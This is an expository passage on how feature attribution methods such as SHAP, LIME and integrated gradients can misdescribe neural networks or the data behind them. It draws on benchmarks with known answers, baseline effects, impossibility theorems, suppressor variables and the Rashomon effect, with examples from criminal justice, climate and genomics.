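They therefore used a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image, and a second network tries to tell these images from real mug shots. As each improves, the generator's images become more realistic. To alter a face, the procedure changes $z$ instead of the pixels. With $m$ for the network that predicts detention and a small step size $\eta$, one step in its simplest form is

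$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,\nabla_z\, m(G(z)).$$

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Train $m$ to predict the judge's decision from a mug shot.
2. Train the generator on mug shots from the same county.
3. Pick a random $z$ and take many small steps to raise or lower the prediction. One such pair of faces had predicted detention rates of 13% and 41%.
4. Show pairs to people outside the project, ask which face has the higher prediction, and tell them the answer each time.
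5. Ask them to describe the difference in their own words, and have assistants group the answers.
6. Have other people rate real mug shots for the property that came up most often.
7. Check whether the ratings are related to the network's predictions and to the judges' decisions.
8. Repeat with the first property held constant, to find a second one.

Step 8 needs a new predictor. To train it, Ludwig and Mullainathan paired each jailed defendant with a released one who had a similar value of the first property, so that this property could no longer help the predictor.

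They first tested the method on age. Viewers picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. For detention, 54 viewers started near chance and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. People who guessed from pairs of real mug shots whom the judge had jailed never did much better than chance (51.4%), presumably because two real faces differ in many irrelevant ways.

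Nearly 40% of the viewers said the faces differed in how *well-groomed* the person looked. In the second round, about 22% of the comments referred to how *heavy-faced* the person was, meaning a wider or fuller face. A separate group of 343 people then rated the real mug shots on a nine-point scale. The table gives the percentage-point change associated with a rating one standard deviation higher. Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall.

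| Property | Network's predicted detention rate | Actual detention rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-groomed | −1.7 | −2.0 |
| Heavy-faced | −2.2 | −2.8 |

Ludwig and Mullainathan had also set aside 19,009 cases that they did not touch until the journal had accepted the article. The main findings also held in those cases.

The associations are substantial compared with the 4.8 points for a violent charge, but the two properties leave most of the network's signal unexplained. Together they account for 0.6% of the variation in judges' decisions, compared with 3.3% for the network's prediction. The grooming result is also less robust. After controlling for demographics, the other facial traits and people's guesses, grooming's association with actual decisions falls by about half and is only marginally significant, while the association for heavy faces hardly changes.

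Using outside viewers addresses what Ludwig and Mullainathan call the "Rorschach test problem", in which researchers who interpret the images themselves may see their own ideas in them. Delavari and colleagues didn't have this protection when they formed their hypotheses. Agreement among outside viewers still doesn't rule out a shared expectation, for instance that scruffy people get into trouble. The main safeguard is the ratings in steps 6 and 7, which come from different people looking at real photographs. These ratings are noisy, with a correlation of only 0.14 between two people's grooming ratings of the same face, which probably makes the measured associations too small.

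The two properties seem to have been new to people who work in the courts. When asked what judges base their decisions on, 15 staff members from a public defender's office and a legal aid society mentioned nothing about appearance except race. But the method can only find properties that people have words for, so an unfamiliar concept would probably go unnamed.

### How a generated pair can mislead

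A counterfactual image can show a change that the predictor ignores. Suppose a generator has two settings, $z_1$ and $z_2$. It gives a face a grooming level of $z_1$ and a skin lightness of $0.5z_1 + z_2$, because the two properties tend to occur together in its training photographs. The predictor's output, $m = -z_1$, depends only on grooming. Its gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so following the gradient to raise the prediction by 2 lowers $z_1$ by 2 and leaves $z_2$ unchanged. Grooming drops by 2, but skin lightness also drops by 1. If viewers find the change in skin lightness more striking, they will name a property that plays no part in the prediction.

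Rating real photographs would not expose this mistake. Skin tone and grooming go together in the photographs too, so ratings of skin tone would correlate with the predictions even if the predictor did not use it. Separating the two requires including both in the same regression. Ludwig and Mullainathan did find that skin tone was correlated with grooming, and they held both constant in the second round. In their regressions, an extra point of grooming goes with a predicted detention rate 1.7 points lower, or 1.5 points lower after controlling for skin tone and all the other known factors. Skin tone therefore doesn't explain the grooming result, though the second round's pairs still seemed to differ slightly in grooming and perhaps in age.

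The generator can also omit features. If it never learned to draw scars, no pair would differ in scars, even if judges reacted strongly to them. The viewers would name something else, and the procedure would not reveal the omission.

These faults matter most when researchers use generated images as evidence about causes. In a final experiment, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked people to act as judges and showed them synthetic faces, randomly altered to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced, with randomly assigned charges and criminal records. Participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Randomisation establishes that something in the altered images affected their choices, but Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that it could be another property that the generator also changed. The participants were also not real judges. A field experiment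 that changed defendants' actual grooming before their hearings would avoid both problems.

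## When an attribution misdescribes the model

The genome edits and the comparisons with judges' real decisions tested hypotheses about the world. They did not show whether the scores described the network correctly, which is hard to check because nobody knows independently what a trained network computes. The parameter randomisation test from the cosmology study can expose a method that ignores the network's weights, but it does not provide a correct answer against which to check the other methods.

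Another common check is to delete the highest-scoring features and see how far the prediction falls. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case where this fails. Suppose a model answers yes if either of two features is present, and both are. Deleting one leaves the answer unchanged, so that feature wrongly appears useless. Retraining on the remaining features, as the cosmologists did, does not establish which features the original model used either, because the new network may rely on different ones.

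To get a real answer key, Zhou and colleagues altered datasets so that a network could succeed only by using something they had planted.

### Artefacts planted in photographs and reviews

The group collected photographs of easily confused bird species and gave each photograph a random label, positive or negative. They then altered part of every positive photograph by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. The birds now carried no information about the label, so a network with high accuracy had to be using the alteration. (The chance of getting 95% of 200 test photographs right by guessing is less than one in $10^{43}$.)

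They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks they measured how much of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell inside the area that the alteration could affect. The share should be close to 100%, however small the area. None of the five methods they tried was consistently close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the area covered 40% of the image, where a random map would score 40%.

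The maps were often worse at showing that a network had relied on the *absence* of a watermark, which requires highlighting the place where the watermark would have been. They also did not reliably pick out faint alterations, which are the ones scientists most need help finding.

The 100% standard is slightly too strict. A network could output +10 with a watermark and −10 without, plus an amount between −1 and 1 that depends on the bird. It would classify every photograph correctly, yet a faithful attribution would give the bird a little of the credit. This could justify a small shortfall, but not a map that looks nearly random.

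A test on beer reviews gave a starker result. The group again assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. They examined the network's *attention weights*, which set how much each word's internal representation counts towards the network's summary of the text. Many people read these weights as an attribution. The network was over 97% accurate, which was possible only by using the articles, but the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received just 8.6% of the attention. One likely reason is that this network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so a weight on "beer" can pass on information from the "the" in front of it.

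An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), found that some methods tend to give high scores to features that matter little to the model. Zhou and colleagues object that its ground truth depended on the network using an object correlated with the label, when the network could have relied on the background alone. They avoid this problem by assigning labels at random, so that only the alteration is useful for predicting them.

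They recommend a "dry run" before any real analysis, in which researchers train a model that has to use a known feature, then check that their chosen method finds it.

### Climate benchmarks with a known formula

Scientists usually want to know how much each input contributed, as well as which inputs the model used. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a dataset in which the correct contributions follow from a formula. Each of its million examples is an artificial map of sea-surface temperature *anomalies* (departures from the usual value for the season) at 458 points. The outcome is a sum of one term per point,

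$$y = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}),$$

where each $C_i$ is a line with several bends that passes through zero. Compared with a map of zero anomalies, point $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$. The group trained a network that accounted for 99% of the variation in $y$, then measured the correlation between each method's scores and the true contributions.

They included *integrated gradients*, a popular method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

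$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

Integrated gradients and input times gradient both reached an average correlation of about 0.8, while the plain gradient scored almost exactly zero. Suppose the formula has slope 3 at one point, where the water is 0.5 degrees colder than usual, and slope 1 at another, where it is 2 degrees warmer. If each slope is constant between zero and these values, the points contribute −1.5 and 2 to the output, but their gradients are 3 and 1. The gradient is a correct measure of how the output would respond to further warming. But because anomalies are negative as often as positive, it indicates almost nothing about whether a point raised or lowered the output.

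The correlation of 0.8 probably understates how well the better methods describe the network, because the true contributions are calculated from the formula, which the network only approximates. Input times gradient describes a linear model's contributions exactly, yet its correlation with the true contributions was only about 0.55 for a linear regression, because the regression fitted the formula poorly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes a ground truth about the model from one about the data-generating process. *AttributionLab* (2023) and *XAI-Units* (2025) eliminate the gap between the two by using networks that the researchers construct by hand instead of training.

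A second benchmark, from *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), uses a convolutional network trained to judge whether circles or squares cover more of an image. The network was 99% accurate. In one example, a circle covers 342 pixels and two squares cover 255, so the circle's pixels should have positive attribution scores and the squares' pixels negative ones. Typical correlations between the attribution scores and the expected scores varied widely.

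| Method | Correlation with the correct attribution |
| --- | --- |
| Deep Taylor, LRP-αβ | 0.1–0.2 |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients, Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP with different rules in different layers | 0.8–0.9 |

Deep Taylor and LRP-αβ highlighted the right shapes but gave them all the same sign. A scientist using either would have concluded that the squares made the network more confident that circles covered more area. The methods in the middle group got most signs right, but their maps were noisy.

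The group then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network to keep all its predictions the same. The shapes now had the value 0 and the background −1, so input times gradient gave every pixel of the shapes a score of zero. Something similar can happen when a scientist switches from kelvins to degrees Celsius.

### What to compare a prediction with

The shift changed the scores because input times gradient compares every input with zero, regardless of what zero represents in the data. Other methods let the user choose the baseline, and that choice can reverse a ranking even for a very simple model.

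Suppose a model estimates global temperature as half the temperature of the tropics plus half that of everywhere else. This year the tropics average 26.2°C and the rest 5.0°C, so the estimate is 15.6°C. The long-term means are 26.0°C and 4.0°C, which give 15.0°C. For a linear model, each region's attribution is its weight times the difference between its temperature and the baseline.

| Baseline | Tropics | Elsewhere | Total |
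| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0°C everywhere | 13.1 | 2.5 | 15.6 |
| Long-term mean | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With a baseline of 0°C, the tropics account for 84% of the total, because they are the main reason the planet is above freezing. With the long-term mean as the baseline, they account for only 17%, because most of this year's extra warmth is elsewhere. Both calculations are correct. If the temperatures were in kelvins, the tropics' share would fall to 52% with a baseline of zero but stay at 17% with the long-term mean.

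In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) show the same effect in a network trained on climate simulations. The network takes a temperature map of a single simulated year and estimates the global temperature with the random year-to-year fluctuations removed. It estimated 15.4°C for one map of 2022, and they explained that estimate in four ways.

| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Main regions highlighted |
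| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4 | Broad band from 55°S to 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3 | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. Someone who compared one method's zero-baseline map with the other's 1850–1880 map would have seen a large disagreement and might have blamed the methods. The group notes that geoscientists typically do not discuss the baseline.

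A scientist asking what has warmed since the nineteenth century needs the second row. The zero baseline also forces the network to extrapolate, because no map in the training data was close to 0°C everywhere.

### When SHAP can do no better than guessing

Even with a sensible baseline, an attribution may not answer the question a scientist has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties:

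- A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their users often cite as a reason to trust them.

Four hypothetical models predict a crop's yield from rainfall. Each model's predicted yield follows straight lines between the values shown, and the last line continues past a rainfall of 1. This year's rainfall is 1, and the baseline is no rain.

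| Model | Yield at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Score for rainfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

There is only one feature, so completeness forces its score to equal the yield at 1 minus the yield at 0. Models A, B and C get a score of 2, although a little more rain would raise the yield in A, lower it in B and leave it unchanged in C. Model D gets a score of 0, although it responds more strongly to extra rain than the others. The gradient at 1 is different for each of the four models.

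The theorem extends this to many features under two conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the input of interest, with part of the baseline lying outside the small range that the question concerns. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with bent straight-line shapes outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Now take any rule that looks only at the attribution and decides which of two behaviours the model has inside the range. Let *specificity* be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* its lowest chance over all models with the second. Then

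$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The result covers questions about how a model behaves near a particular input, such as whether a small change in a feature changes the output, whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output, and whether the network responds to the watermark on this X-ray. It does not rule out using SHAP to measure contributions relative to a baseline, which the climate benchmarks tested. Sarpong and Commey mention that some evaluations treat completeness as a measure of faithfulness. SHAP passes such a test automatically, but models A, B and C show that passing guarantees little about faithfulness.

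Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, so SHAP could still work well on the networks people train in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and found the true answers by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing. The image result matters less for science because the questions were about single pixels, which scientists seldom ask about.

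*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar weakness for 116 features inside a language model. The researchers changed the features directly and compared the effects with SHAP's scores. In the linear-model part of the study, the scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect but −0.05 with its direction. The linear models' own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. This makes sense because a linear model's SHAP value is the weight times the feature's difference from its baseline, so the sign flips whenever the feature is below the baseline. The effect of raising the feature depends only on the weight.

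Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. By their formula, each random change has a 40% chance of exposing such a response, so five evaluations find it with probability $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$. If the model has no such response, the test never reports one. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all vary at once, the same reliability takes about 20,000 evaluations. That is practical for most networks, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach suits a researcher who already suspects particular features.

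The BPNet researchers had one when their attributions suggested the spacing rule, and they tested it by running the network directly.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use attribution methods, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

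Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed with integrated gradients, but the two groups agreed poorly with each other. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this explanation on the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion like that of weather. They trained a network to forecast the system a short time ahead. Because they knew the equations, they could also calculate the scores each type of method should give for the real system, and they used these as references.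 Except for LRP-αβ, the sizes of each method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for its own type and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for another type.

Methods can also disagree when they share a baseline. For the model $f = a^2b$ at $a = b = 1$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are ½ for each feature, while integrated gradients gives ⅔ to $a$ and ⅓ to $b$. *GRANITE* (2026) traces such differences to interactions between features and to how each method fills in missing features when the features depend on one another. It then searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree. A single method can also produce conflicting explanations. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examined networks that detect floods in radar images, emphasises that the scores change with how the user blanks out parts of the image.

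Agreement between attribution methods is limited evidence that they are right, because methods "can still be jointly wrong", in the words of the flood study. In the comparison by Krishna and colleagues, attributions from LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs. Both methods hide the same patches of the image and rerun the network, so if the network handles hidden patches badly, both will be wrong in the same way.

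In *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recommend that biologists run several methods with several settings. If the results conflict, they advise testing the methods on a case with a known answer, such as an established binding motif, or doing experiments if no such case exists.

### Guarantees of stability

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tries to attach a guarantee to an individual explanation. It shows the model only the features that an attribution marks as important, then measures *soft stability*, the probability that the prediction stays the same when a limited number of the hidden features are revealed at random. Anyone can estimate this for any attribution method by revealing random sets of hidden features and counting how often the prediction stays the same.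 By a standard statistical bound, 150 trials give the probability to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. Earlier guarantees required heavily smoothed models, which reduced their accuracy, and were often very weak.

A high score means that the selected features are enough to keep the prediction stable when the others are hidden, but they may not be the ones the model used when given the full input. An explanation that marks the whole input as important is also perfectly stable. The result depends on how features are hidden, so the choice of baseline matters here too.

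Other researchers use "stability" for the requirement that similar inputs have similar explanations. Chen and colleagues report that SHAP and LIME can violate this requirement, and that no method is the most stable on every dataset. Higgs and colleagues doubt that the requirement suits every science. Near a tipping point, a tiny change in today's weather can lead to a very different forecast, and a correct explanation should change with the forecast.

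In an experiment on the Lorenz system, the network's gradients were closest to those of the true equations in the unstable region, where its forecasts were worst, and furthest from them in the calm regions, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly in the calm regions, so a network can forecast well there even with the wrong gradients. The gradient method had calculated the network's gradients correctly in both kinds of region.

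## When the model is described correctly and the world is not

A better network might have learned the right gradients for the Lorenz system. In other cases a better model would not help, because an attribution can describe the best possible model exactly and still mislead readers about the data-generating process.

### A feature that cancels noise

Suppose one instrument records a signal $S$ mixed with noise $N$, and another records only the noise. $S$ and $N$ are independent and both average zero. The outcome is the signal itself:

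$$X_1 = S + N, \qquad X_2 = N, \qquad Y = S.$$

The best model is $f = X_1 - X_2$, which is always exactly right. When $S = 1$ and $N = 0.5$, the instruments read 1.5 and 0.5. With a baseline of zero, input times gradient, integrated gradients and the usual SHAP values all give contributions of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct answer, 1.

A scientist might conclude from the −0.5 that $X_2$ is associated with lower outcomes. That would be a spurious finding, because $X_2$ is noise unrelated to $Y$. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. Similarly, a cook who weighs flour in a bowl has to subtract the bowl's weight, but that doesn't mean heavier bowls hold less flour.

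Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used the same two equations to warn brain researchers about this problem. In their example, one channel picks up brain activity plus the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. A classifier that distinguishes two mental states gives both channels equally large weights. This is harmless in a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because the device only has to identify the state correctly, but a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

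In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The uninformative channel has a correlation of 0.04 with the experimental condition and the informative one 0.83, and combining them raises the correlation to 0.92. The weights somewhat overstate the problem, because the informative channel varies much more. Multiplying each weight by its channel's standard deviation gives about 0.8 for the uninformative channel and 1.8 for the informative one, so SHAP would still tend to rank the informative channel higher.

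Looking only at the top of the ranking does not always solve the problem. Suppose $Y$ also had a small component $0.1T$, which a third instrument measured. If $T$ and $N$ varied equally, the third instrument would contribute a tenth as much as $X_2$, even though, unlike $X_2$, it predicts part of the outcome on its own.

The usual faithfulness tests cannot detect the mistake, because the attribution is faithful to the model. Deleting $X_2$ changes the prediction from 1 to 1.5. If $S$ and $N$ each have variance 1, shuffling $X_2$ raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling $X_1$ raises it to 4.

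Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how popular methods behave in a slightly more general case. The outcome is one of two classes, only the first feature depends on the class, and the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear model weights the features in the proportion

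$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},$$

so it uses the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated. The gradient, permutation importance, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients then all give the suppressor a non-zero score. A counterfactual explanation, which looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would flip the decision, changes the suppressor too.

The methods that gave $X_2$ zero importance all used the correlations in the data as well as the model. One is the *pattern* that Haufe and colleagues proposed for linear models, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the first example, if $S$ has variance 1, this covariance is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. Another method averages the predictions over all cases with the same value of a feature, as Freiesleben and colleagues did with the Portuguese grades. In the first example, this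 average is zero for every value of $X_2$.

A drawback of these methods is that they would also give zero to each of the two fair coins whose outcome is 1 when they differ, because a single coin, like $X_2$, is informative only once the other feature is known. The scientist therefore has to decide which kind of association to look for.

It is unclear how often suppressors mislead scientists in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that SHAP, LIME, LRP and several other methods failed to reject suppressors, but describes the effect of suppressors on real explanations as hard to estimate. Wilming and colleagues add that a real suppressor will seldom be perfectly unrelated to the outcome. A simple precaution is to train a model on the suspicious feature alone. If that model does no better than guessing, the feature helps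 only in combination with others.

The mistake is most harmful when someone acts on it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor, and doing so can change the model's prediction but not the outcome.

### True to the model or true to the data

When features are correlated, Shapley values also depend on how the user fills in the "absent" ones. The two common versions are *interventional* Shapley values, which draw the missing values from the data without regard to the features that are present, and *observational* ones, which use only values that are plausible given those features.

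Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, and a second feature, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and both equal 1 in the case to be explained. The interventional values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The observational values are averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. If $x_2$ comes first, it gets 0.8, the expected prediction given $x_2 = 1$, and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.2. If $x_1$ comes first, it gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The averages are 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$, even though the model doesn't use $x_2$.

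Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in health records of 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received observational credit because it is correlated with the features the model used.

They argue that neither version is right in general. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. In a test on real loan records, they replaced each applicant's features, one at a time, with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked feature. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

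A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the cells rather than the model. To test this case, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a *Lasso*, a linear model with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. A Lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group, and those may not be the ones that affect the response. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the interventional one because it spread credit to genes that the model had dropped. An *Elastic Net* spreads the credit without a change of explanation method, because its penalty makes the model itself share weight among correlated genes.

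The name "true to the data" overstates what observational values show, because they spread credit among correlated features. This is useful for drawing up a list of genes to test, where it is important not to miss a real one, but the list will also contain genes that are merely correlated with the real ones. Observational values are also harder to compute, since they require an estimate of how all the features vary together. (Chen and colleagues assumed a multivariate normal distribution.) Interventional values avoid that step but require running the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur.

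Observational values also give the suppressor a nonzero score. Suppose $S$ and $N$ are normally distributed with variance 1, and again $S = 1$ and $N = 0.5$. Knowing only that $X_1 = 1.5$ gives an expected signal of 0.75, because half of the variance of $X_1$ is noise. Knowing only $X_2$ leaves the expected signal at 0. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.875 to $X_1$ and 0.125 to $X_2$, so the suppressor's score has shrunk and changed sign. Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for their classification problem.

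### Many good models with different explanations

If $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$ and the outcome equals both, then the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ all predict the outcome perfectly. When both features equal 1, their contributions to the prediction are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) respectively. Each attribution describes its own model correctly, but no amount of data of this kind could show which model is right.

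The statistician Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* is the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. It can be large even without exact copies. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the effect to noise in the world. When outcomes are partly random, even the best model makes many errors, and a model that relies on different features may make only slightly more.

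In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. The regressions used 100 random divisions of the patients into training and test sets, with 100 settings of the *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, for each division. Models with strong and weak penalties differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions under strong penalties and in none under weak ones. For CCK, the figures were 2 and 87.

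Both genes may well be associated with cancer. It would be wrong to conclude that a gene missing from one model's list doesn't matter, or that the list is the only genetic signature of a tumour.

Researchers often try to avoid the problem by averaging attributions over many settings. Bensmail simulated this practice and found that HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 averaged reports. The typical report shared 41 of its 50 genes with some single model, but which model depended mainly on the range of penalties the researcher happened to try. Bensmail also refitted a published biomarker analysis on 20 resamples of its patients. No gene in the averaged top 50 was in the top 50 of all 20 refits, and the closest refit shared only 23 of its top 50 genes with the averaged list.

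Researchers can instead report how much a feature's importance varies across the Rashomon set. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes methods that estimate this range, or that keep only the comparisons on which the good models agree. It also discusses unobserved confounding, where an unmeasured variable affects both a feature and the outcome. Comparing models cannot reveal this by itself, because the variable is missing from all of them.

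### How often explanations match a known formula

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how these problems affect ordinary SHAP and LIME analyses. They first reviewed 181 business papers that made substantial use of either method. In 42.5% of them, researchers treated the explanations as facts about the data, for example by writing that a feature increases customer churn when the analysis had shown only that it increases *predicted* churn. The figure was 16.1% for the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% for the rest.

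A paper counted only if it described its results as facts about the real outcome, drew recommendations from them and never limited its claims to the model. The sample was not random, since the group stopped its main search after finding 150 suitable papers among more than a thousand results. The review also does not measure how often these conclusions were wrong.

To find out how often it would be wrong, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets from known formulas. Each had 5,000 examples and a yes-or-no outcome. The datasets covered all $3^4 = 81$ combinations of the number of features (10, 20 or 30), the strength of correlation (0, 0.5 or 1), the number of squared terms (0, 5 or 10) and the number of products of two features (0, 5 or 10). For each dataset they searched several families of models for the best predictor and explained it with SHAP and LIME.

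They scored the explanations in two ways. *Direction alignment* measures whether an explanation gets the sign of an effect right. For SHAP, they raised or lowered one feature, recomputed its SHAP value, and checked whether that value moved in the same direction as the true outcome. Comparing SHAP values at two feature values avoids the mistake of reading direction from the sign of a single SHAP value. The measure is the share of these checks that agree, so guessing would give about 0.5. For LIME, they used the sign of the coefficient.

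*Strength alignment* compares rankings. They ranked the features by average absolute score, did the same for the true formula, and computed the Spearman correlation

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{d(d^2 - 1)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks. With five features, swapping the top two gives $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, while swapping the first and last gives $1 - 192/120 = -0.6$.

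On average, both methods did well, and SHAP did better than LIME. LIME's mean direction alignment was at least 0.9 for every size of feature change tested except the largest. But in the worst datasets, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment each fell to about 0.5, which means the sign LIME gave for an effect was no more reliable than a coin toss. A researcher with real data has no true formula to compare against, so they cannot tell directly whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

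These conditions were also fairly easy for the methods. Every feature in the formula was measured, and only one pair of features was correlated, whereas a real dataset may have hundreds of correlated genes or survey answers. Even so, correlation reduced alignment more than any other property of the data.

### Accuracy and agreement as warning signs

When Wang and colleagues trained models of varying quality on each dataset, the more accurate models had better explanations. A gain of five percentage points in accuracy went with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction alignment. But SHAP could still rank features differently in models of nearly equal accuracy. The group compared its rankings across the ten best models for each dataset, which were all within three points of one another in accuracy. In one dataset, the same feature came first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another. On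 average, a feature's rank varied by about a tenth of the number of features, or two places out of 20.

Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but insufficient. The evidence that it is insufficient is strong, but accuracy needs to be high only relative to what the data allow. In another of their simulations, a model of app downloads was only 72% accurate, mainly because the outcome was noisy, and models trained in the same way reached at least 98% once the noise was smaller. Freiesleben and colleagues note that even the best possible model will have a large error if the features contain little information about the outcome. A low score can therefore mean that the model is poor or that the outcome is hard to predict.

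Disagreement among the ten models was the more useful warning sign. The group measured *explanation agreement* as the average Spearman correlation between pairs of models' feature rankings, and *prediction agreement* as the share of cases for which two models gave the same answer. They then checked how well each measure tracked alignment with the true formula across the datasets.

| Method | Type of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
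| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

Agreement between models' explanations is a good guide to whether a ranking is right, but a poor one for the direction of an effect. For SHAP, agreement accounts for about 63% of the variation in strength alignment but only 11% of the variation in direction alignment. Agreement is informative about rankings partly because, if ten models give ten different rankings, at most one can match the truth.

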